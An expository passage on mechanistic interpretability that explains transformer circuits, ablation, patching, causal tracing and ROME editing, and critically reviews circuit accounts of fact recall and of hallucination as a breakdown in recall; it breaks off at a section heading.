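# Hallucination and in-context learning explained by circuits inside language models

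## Circuits, hallucination and in-context learning: the basic notions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain these predictions by the computations inside the network. Many of their explanations describe a circuit, a set of components and connections in the network that they claim carries out one behaviour. A good deal of this work is on hallucination and in-context learning. A model hallucinates when it gives a plausible answer that is false or unsupported. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

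Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed a link between hallucination and in-context learning. They looked for the circuits a model needs to complete a stored fact, then examined how those circuits differed when the model hallucinated and when its prompt contained examples. Understanding their proposal and the work that followed requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

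### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The official language of France is", a language model first splits it into tokens, the units in which it processes text. This prompt has six tokens, one per word, though rarer words often split into several. The model then turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model that Yao and colleagues used for many of their experiments, each embedding has 1,024 numbers. Every token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 medium), and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it.

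Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component in a layer, and they carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 medium has 16 of them per layer. A head computes three short vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

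This matters for the France prompt because the model must produce its answer at the last position, which is the word "is". At the start, the vector there encodes only the word "is" and its position in the sequence. Information about France or languages has to arrive through attention heads. If a head gives most of its weight to "France" when it computes its output for "is", it brings part of the information the model has built up at "France" to the last position.

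The second kind of component, the MLP layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge.

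After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If " French" has the highest probability, the model has completed the fact.

### The model as a graph

Because every component adds to the residual stream and none overwrites it, the state of the stream is a plain sum. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, $R_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $I$ the input embedding, $A_{l,j}$ the output of attention head $j$ in layer $l$, and $M_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. Each layer computes $R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l$, starting from $R_0 = I$, so after the last layer $L$

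$$R_L = I + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l\Big).$$

The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component uses it. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input this step mostly reweights the terms.

The input to a head in layer 10 is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP layer below it. Researchers can therefore delete one earlier head's term from the input of one later component while the other later components still receive it. Because each connection can be cut separately in this way, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and 24 MLP layers, which together with the input and the output make 410 nodes. Every pair of nodes has an edge except pairs of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel.

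Although their outputs are added together, the components do not work independently. Each output depends non-linearly on the earlier terms in the sum, so removing an early term can change many later ones.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph whose nodes and edges together account for a particular behaviour. Yao and colleagues use "knowledge circuit" for the subgraph that a model needs to complete a stored fact, and they traced one for the language of France. Some circuits are meant to cover a whole task, and researchers find them by averaging over a dataset of similar prompts. Others describe the computation on a single prompt. Either kind is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

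### Tools for finding and testing circuits

The most direct method is ablation, switching off a component or an edge and observing the effect. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts, which preserves its typical contribution and removes only what was specific to this prompt. Yao and colleagues zero one edge at a time and score it by how much the log probability of the correct answer drops. For example, if cutting an edge lowers the probability of " French" from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. They leave edges that score below a chosen threshold out of the circuit.

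Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value that the same component had on another prompt. Suppose the model runs once on the France prompt and once on the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "France". In a third run, again on the Japan prompt, the researcher inserts the output that one head had produced for France. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, measure the effect as the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

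$$\text{effect} = \frac{P(\text{patched}) - P(\text{corrupted})}{P(\text{clean}) - P(\text{corrupted})}.$$

If " French" has a probability of 0.80 on the France prompt, 0.02 on the Japan prompt and 0.41 after the patch, the effect is 0.5. By this measure, half of the difference in probability between the two prompts passes through that head.

Other tools read activations (the vectors the model computes as it runs) without altering them. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores, which shows the layer at which " French" reaches the top. In early layers the list is often gibberish because the vectors are not yet in the form the output step requires. Applying the same multiplication to the output of a single head or MLP layer shows which tokens that component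 promotes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from an activation. The property might be a word's part of speech or whether the model's upcoming answer will be correct.

Single neurons are awkward units for any of this work, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that concepts must share neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It is a small additional network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Its training minimises

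$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active and $D$ rebuilds the activation from that list. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. A direction that stands for a recognisable concept, such as France or a request for a language, is called a feature. A transcoder is a close relative that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does, from input to output, by way of the same kind of sparse list.

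Transcoders make attribution graphs possible. To build one for a prompt, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, draw each active feature as a node, and add edges to show how features directly influence later features and the answer. The graph is much easier to read than a diagram of numbered heads, but it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original.

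Reading an activation gives weaker evidence than intervening on it. A probe that predicts a property accurately shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect downstream, or that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property. For instance, a probe for hallucination could do quite well by detecting that the subject of the question has a rare name. One partial safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. The logit lens has the same weakness, since a token decodable at layer 12 may play no part in what layer 13 computes.

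An intervention addresses this objection by changing the activation and recording what happens to the output, but it can mislead in other ways. Setting a head to zero may put later layers in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so a fall in accuracy may reflect general disruption more than the loss of what that head contributed. Other components also sometimes compensate for the missing head, which makes it look dispensable even if it has a real role in the intact model. Even a clean result supports only a narrow conclusion. If adding a direction to the residual stream makes a model refuse requests, that direction can cause refusal, but the model may represent refusal in other places too.

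### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or unsupported by anything the model has learned or been given. The term covers two different failures. If a model completes the France prompt with "Dutch", it makes a false claim about the world. If a model summarises a news article and adds a date that the article does not mention, it departs from the text it was given, even if the date is right.

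Benchmarks usually measure one or the other. The leaderboard described in TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* measures the second. Vectara, which runs it, gives models short documents to summarise and counts the summaries that contain information absent from the original. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on a test from early 2026 that separately checked whether the sources a model cited existed and whether they supported what the model attributed to them. On research questions with web search, Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had an error rate of 7% on the first check and 29.5% on the second. Access to real documents made invented references much rarer than before, but the model still often misreported what the documents contained.

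The circuit studies deal mainly with false claims about the world that a model makes from stored knowledge alone. Current models still make such claims. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, the model with the best overall score, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a hallucination rate of 11%. This rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. In about one in nine of those cases, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

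Sometimes there is no fact to recall. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that do not exist. Across six models, including older open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3, the hallucination rate was 33.4% for questions about what such a term means and 16.2% for questions about whether it exists. The models could often report that a thing was not real, but were still prone to define it when the question assumed it existed. This suggests that a model can have information that would prevent a hallucination and fail to use it, although behaviour alone cannot show where inside the model the failure occurs.

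### In-context learning

The term "in-context learning" also has two senses, and experiments on each measure different things. The more common sense today is few-shot performance. Given the prompt "France: French. Japan: Japanese. Brazil:", a model should continue with "Portuguese", which requires inferring the task from the two examples. Researchers measure this ability as the share of correct answers over many such prompts, often compared with the share for the same questions without the examples.

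The older sense of in-context learning is the token-loss difference, which measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in a long text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In a story about an invented character, Ilse Marwick, the model might give "Marwick" a probability of 1% after the first "Ilse", for a loss of 4.6. By the tenth mention, the probability might be 90% and the loss 0.1. The token-loss difference averages such drops over all tokens and many texts.

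A circuit that explains a large token-loss difference may explain little about few-shot performance. A model could predict "Marwick" by finding the earlier "Ilse" and copying the word that followed. Copying would not help with Brazil, because "Portuguese" appears nowhere in the prompt. The model must instead combine the task shown by the examples with a fact it learned in training.

### Separate machinery, or recall put to other uses

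*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of language models, lists hallucination and in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain within a single framework. Yao and colleagues' account, if correct, would partly explain both in the same terms. They argue that when a model hallucinates, the circuit for the fact either lacks a head that carries the right information to the final position or has one that selects the wrong information. When the prompt contains examples, new attention heads join the circuit. On this view, both behaviours are altered uses of the circuits that recall facts.

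Alternatively, each may depend on its own components, such as ones that control whether the model answers at all, or heads that represent a task regardless of which facts it involves. Ablation can in principle help distinguish these two possibilities. The case for separate components grows stronger if researchers can switch some off and reduce hallucination while recall of true facts stays intact, or remove few-shot learning while the model still completes the France prompt. If the same interventions also damage recall, the components are at least partly shared.

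## How a model recalls a stored fact

To judge whether hallucination and in-context learning reuse the circuits for fact recall, we need to know how recall works. Most research on recall uses facts with a subject (France), a relation (official language) and an attribute (French). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the attribute from its weights.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

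MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored knowledge. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector at one token position, the rows $k_i$ of the first matrix are "keys" and the rows $v_i$ of the second are "values". (They are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches a key, the function $f$ sets negative matches to zero, and the layer outputs the values in proportion to the matches. If this works as a memory, each key should respond to a recognisable kind of text, and its value should promote a suitable next token.

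The team tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated the key most, and asked graduate students to describe any pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers responded mostly to surface features, such as whether the text ended in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. The link between keys and their values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed the sentence beginning that activated its key most in up to 3.5% of cases, which is rare but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

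These patterns are phrases and topics, not facts, and the same experiments give little support to the idea of one memory per fact. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's memories. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the decomposition into memories, and compares them with the features that sparse autoencoders find.

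### Causal tracing

A key that responds to a topic may play no part in recalling facts about it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) intervened on the model to find which components are involved in recall. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the subject with random noise instead of replacing it with another subject.

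Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The researchers keep the noise but restore the vector at one position and one layer to its value from a run without noise. The indirect effect of that vector is how much probability the correct answer regains.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output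 memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP layer. It takes a key vector $k_*$ that represents the subject and finds, by optimisation, a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The new matrix is

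$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The method keeps interference with other memories small by using the matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, which describes how keys usually vary. On a standard editing benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Editing one MLP layer is therefore enough to change an answer, but this alone does not show that the old fact was stored in that layer.

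### From the subject to the answer in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model picks one attribute from everything it has stored about a subject, a question causal tracing had left open. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over several neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also cancelled the outputs of whole attention or MLP layers. The results suggested that recall happens in three steps.

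Early MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. When researchers applied the logit lens to this vector for "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the later layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP outputs cut this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

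Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but the effect peaked in later layers, so information about the relation seems to arrive before critical information about the subject.

Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy it. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer, so attention heads may store part of the knowledge.

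Researchers have since largely kept the claims from these 2020 to 2023 accounts that early MLP layers enrich the last token of the subject and that attention heads bring the needed attribute to the end of the prompt. They have disputed how late the extraction happens, whether the relation only selects an attribute, and whether a fact has a location at all.

### The circuit for the language of France

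Yao and colleagues objected that most earlier studies looked at MLP layers or attention heads in isolation. They searched for whole circuits in GPT-2 medium and large, and did preliminary checks on TinyLLaMA, a small model of a different design. Their dataset had 47 relations and covered word forms, common sense and social stereotypes as well as factual knowledge.

The search applies the zero ablation described earlier to each edge of the full graph in a fixed order. If cutting an edge lowers the log probability of the correct answer by less than a threshold (0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 were tried), the search deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. This took one to two days of computing for one type of knowledge in GPT-2 medium.

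Two kinds of attention head stood out in the results. A mover head attends from the last position to the subject and brings information about it forward. A relation head attends to the words that state the relation and promotes related tokens. Both appear in the circuit for "The official language of France is", where L14H13 stands for head 13 in layer 14, counting from zero:

- L14H13 is a relation head. It attends to the word "language" and its output promotes tokens such as "language" and "Language".
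- L14H7 is a mover head. It attends to "France", and its output already promotes "French". It has a direct edge to the model's output as well as one to MLP 17.
- MLP 17, the MLP layer in layer 17, receives input from both heads and from a third head, L15H0. After this layer, "French" is the top token at the last position.
- L18H14, a relation head, and L20H6, a mover head, then raise its probability further.

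The mover head also depends on the relation. Its strongest input comes from L7H14, an earlier relation head whose output promotes several language tokens, including "Arabic". Yao and colleagues suggest that L7H14 signals to the mover head which kind of attribute to extract, but they did not confirm this. L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies, so its role may not be limited to languages.

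Ablation gives better evidence that mover heads and relation heads do different jobs. When the researchers removed a mover head, the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" rose, so the model still favoured languages but had lost information about the country. Removing a relation head instead raised the probabilities of words such as "a" and "that", which are not languages.

Some earlier studies proposed that a mover head brings the word "France" itself to the last position, where an MLP layer converts it into "French". Yao and colleagues reject this for their example because the logit lens shows almost no probability for "France" at the last position in any layer, while the output of L14H7 already contains the answer. They therefore agree with Geva and colleagues that such heads extract the attribute. However, the logit lens detects only what is in a form close to the model's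 output, so it could miss a representation of France in some other form.

They disagree with the three-step account about timing. In their experiments, the correct answer climbed the ranking gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues had placed extraction in the upper layers. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the extracting heads in the 2023 study were mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48, and L14H7, in the 15th of 24 layers, falls within the same range relative to model depth. The two teams also used different measures. Geva and colleagues counted cases in which a single attention layer's output ranked the answer first, while the other team tracked the answer's rank in the whole residual stream. That rank can improve early because the model has begun to rank languages higher, before any information specific to France arrives. The pattern also varies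 between models, since in TinyLLaMA the answer rose abruptly within a few layers.

### Adding up partial answers

Mover and relation heads could also work in parallel, each contributing part of the evidence for the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found this in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They computed how much each head directly added to the logit of each possible answer, and split that amount by the tokens it came from. They called a head a subject head if it contributed more than ten times as much through the subject's tokens as through the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true.

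On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads promote attributes of the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads promote many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also promote countries in general. The model answers "Italy" because it is the attribute that both subject heads and relation heads promote. Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone would leave "Italy" tied with another token, but together they give "Italy" 6 and the other two 3 each, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as likely as either of them.

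Subject heads can extract an attribute that is irrelevant to the prompt. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted "basketball". This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the three-step account, in which the relation selects the attribute before a head extracts it. Relation heads depend little on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important relation heads, accuracy did not fall on average, although preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

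The France ablations fit this account well, since removing a mover head left the general support for languages in place. But they do not show that the two kinds of head are independent, and the link from L7H14 to the mover head suggests that they are not entirely independent in GPT-2 medium.

### Can a circuit recall facts on its own?

If a circuit contains everything the model needs to recall a kind of fact, it should still recall such facts with the rest of the model switched off. Yao and colleagues tested this for 14 relations in GPT-2 medium. They built each circuit from facts that the model completed correctly, then ran it alone on those facts and on held-out facts with the same relation. They scored it by Hit@10, the share of facts for which the correct answer is among the ten most probable tokens.

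On average, the circuits scored 0.73 on the facts used to build them. On held-out facts they scored 0.47, compared with 0.44 for the full model and 0.00 for random circuits of the same size. According to the paper, the circuits make up less than 10% of the graph. By edge count alone, the share is less than 1%, since the listed circuits have between 92 and 573 edges and a graph of GPT-2 medium at this level of detail has about 81,000.

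| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Gender linked to an occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
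| Average of all 14 relations | – | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits often do not reproduce what the full model does on individual relations. On held-out facts, they beat the full model on five relations, did worse on four and tied on five. The averages of 0.47 and 0.44 are similar because large gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

Yao and colleagues suggest that some circuits do better than the full model because its other components add noise. The search method could also explain this. An edge whose removal makes the right answer more probable has a negative score, so the search deletes it and keeps edges that favour the right answers on the facts used for the search. The resulting circuit can beat the model on similar facts without faithfully copying how the model recalls them.

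Hit@10 is also a lenient metric. A circuit that promotes common languages can often get the right one into the top ten without using any information about the country in question. Relation heads do roughly that, so a good Hit@10 score does not show that the circuit has retrieved the individual fact. Random circuits are a weak comparison because a graph with so few randomly chosen edges can hardly produce sensible output. A circuit built for a different relation would have been a harder test.

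On capital cities, the circuit scored 1.00 on the facts used to build it and 0.00 on the held-out facts. The full model also scored 0.00 on the held-out capitals, so there was no successful recall for the circuit to reproduce, and its score doesn't show that it failed to generalise. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the same model has the right answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals and all 24 official languages in the dataset, which is hard to reconcile with held-out scores of 0.00 and 0.16. The samples are also tiny. With half of 24 facts held out, the circuit's apparent advantage on official languages comes down to about seven facts.

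### Does a fact have a location?

ROME's success encouraged the view that particular MLP weights store a fact and that causal tracing can find them. If so, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

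Tracing effects were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse where tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, where the layer explained much less. Tracing effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

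Hase and colleagues still accept that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. They treat where a change to the weights can alter the answer as a separate question, since an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The knowledge circuits of edited models are consistent with this. Yao and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 medium answer "Intel" when asked who created the Platform Controller Hub. After the edit, a mover head that had previously carried "controller" forward carried "Intel" instead. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. The edit seems to have added a strong signal that existing heads pick up, rather than replacing a stored fact.

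A more radical objection is that what researchers find in MLP weights is not knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a method that traces a fact to between two and five MLP neurons to grammar instead. In the language model BERT, the method identified one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these", in the same upper layers where it finds neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which merely tends to occur with plural nouns. The edits reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between grammatical and ungrammatical forms.

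ROME changed answers much more reliably, but the changes did not carry over to related prompts as a change of belief should. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of which tokens go together. The failed reversal is weak support for this, because unedited models also often complete a fact in one direction but fail in the other. The tooth-pain example is stronger evidence, because the two prompts differ only by a synonym.

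Even if early MLP layers do store facts, it may not be possible to tell which neuron stores which fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports 1,500 athletes play. They found that early attention layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, and several early MLP layers then look up the athlete. A simplified version of this process with five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names. They could read the sport from the resulting vector with a simple linear projection. But they could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer, and considered their attempt to explain its inner workings mostly a failure. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the result. Their findings support the enrichment step only at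 the level of whole layers and for one narrow type of fact.

There may also be no general rule about which components store facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* shows mathematically that attention and MLP weights can both serve as memories, with a capacity that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In a synthetic recall task, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question if either part is large enough. Trained models seem to differ in how much they use each. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened separately on attention and MLP layers in several model families. It confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-style models, but found that the newer Qwen models rely more on attention. The division of labour in the France circuit, which comes from GPT-2 medium,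 may therefore not apply to newer models.

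## Hallucination as a breakdown in recall

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, or because it has the fact in its weights but fails to recall it. The earliest circuit accounts explain many hallucinations as failures of recall. In these accounts, either the early MLP layers add too little information about the subject to its vector, or an attention head carries the wrong attribute to the end of the prompt. Recall that works normally can also produce a false answer, but that is a separate account with different evidence.

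### The currency of Malaysia

Yao and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called". The expected answer is "Ringgit", but GPT-2 produced "Malaysian". Both words had built up inside the model before layer 15, where a mover head, L15H10, extracted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" rose in rank again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to become the output.

The researchers claim that when the model hallucinates, the circuit either lacks an effective mover head or has one that selects the wrong information. They base this general claim on one documented error, the Malaysia example, which illustrates the second fault. They give no example of a circuit without an effective mover head. The appendix on hallucination adds no cases or counts, only a guess that two circuits may be competing.

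It is also doubtful that the example is a hallucination. The currency's full name is the Malaysian ringgit, so a model that produced "Malaysian" and then "ringgit" would have been right. The analysis covers only the next token, so it cannot rule this out.

To get from such a case to a cause of hallucination, the argument needs three premises:

1. The model has stored the right fact.
2. The circuit is the route by which the model expresses that fact.
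3. A particular component on this route behaves differently when the answer is wrong.

The conclusion is that this component causes the error. For Malaysia, the appearance of "Ringgit" in the middle layers is reasonable evidence that the model stores the fact. The evidence about how the fact moves through the model comes mostly from other prompts, such as one about France, where removing a mover head removed information about the country. Yao and colleagues report no such ablation for Malaysia. They also don't say whether their search used "Ringgit" or "Malaysian" as its target, which matters because the search keeps the edges that support the target. A mover head can also be "missing" from a circuit because its contribution fell below the threshold.

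The evidence that L15H10 behaves differently on errors is its output on this one prompt, with no comparison to prompts where the model gets the currency right. Such comparisons should be possible, since GPT-2 medium has the right currency among its top ten tokens for 25 of the 30 countries in the dataset. Even if all three premises were established, the conclusion would not follow, because "Malaysian" was already strong before layer 15 and the head may have passed on an earlier mistake.

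### Is the fact stored?

The best evidence that models often store facts they fail to produce comes from their behaviour. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two from subject to object and two from object to subject. To pass a question, a model had to get more than half of its gradable responses right.

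GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, models trained to use it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This fits the idea that reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored. However, the test for knowing a fact is strict, because failing any of the four questions counts as a failure to recall it.

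In the Gemma 3 family, 85% of facts were neither encoded nor known in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The premise that the fact is stored is therefore most plausible for large recent models and least plausible for models the size of GPT-2 medium, which has about 0.35 billion parameters and in which Yao and colleagues traced their circuits.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) also suggests that models get rare facts wrong because they lack the knowledge. It compared Pythia with Mamba, which has no attention heads, after both had learned from the same data. The 2.8-billion-parameter version of each answered 3 of 200 questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. A faulty mover head cannot explain Mamba's errors, while missing knowledge would explain the errors of both models. But with scores this close to zero,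 the test could not have detected a modest contribution from attention.

### Early and late failures

Even if a model has stored a fact, recall could fail at more than one point. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate failures in the early MLP layers from those in the later attention layers. They tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries.

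For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and looked for the right answer. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the model had not retrieved enough about the subject. If it did, they called the error an extraction hallucination, meaning that attention had failed to pick the right attribute from those retrieved.

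| Model | Queries answered correctly | Errors classed as enrichment | Errors classed as extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These shares depend heavily on the 1% rule, which is lenient. In Llama-2, an answer passes if it ranks in the top 320 tokens in at least one of 32 layers. A token with a random, independent rank in each layer would pass more than a quarter of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but a common answer such as "France" could also pass for many unrelated subjects. In some extraction hallucinations, therefore, the model may never have had the fact.

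The difference between models is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment failures because it lacks general world knowledge, yet it answered slightly more queries correctly than Pythia. Instead, the logit lens may decode GPT-J's MLP outputs less well.

They had sorted the two groups by a readout alone, and their causal test gives the split better support because an intervention also separates them. In this variant of causal tracing, they added noise to the prompt and kept only the noise samples that turned the model towards the right answer. They then ran the noisy prompt again, but reset one MLP or attention output to its value from the original, wrong run. If the model moved back towards the wrong answer, that output had contributed to the error. The largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment hallucinations, and from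 upper attention layers at the last position for extraction hallucinations.

This procedure patches outputs from the wrong run into the corrected one, so it shows which outputs can bring an error back. The paper interprets the result as if the patch had gone the other way and repaired the error. It is also unclear why the noise helps. It may blur the subject enough to weaken the wrong answer without restoring recall. The noise seldom worked for enrichment hallucinations, where 86% of noise samples failed to change the model's preference, compared with 45% for extraction hallucinations. The patches also replaced the combined output of a whole attention layer, so they do not show which heads were involved.

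Yu and colleagues also looked for outward signs of the two kinds of error. They measured how strongly a subject was associated with an answer by the inner product of their input embeddings. In extraction hallucinations, this averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In enrichment hallucinations, both associations were weaker, at 0.81 and 0.47. They add that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but their figures show the opposite, since average entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 4.54 for enrichment and 4.76 for extraction. The association scores complicate the breakdown account, because a head that passes on the more strongly associated answer may be doing what it always does.

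### Do components behave differently on errors?

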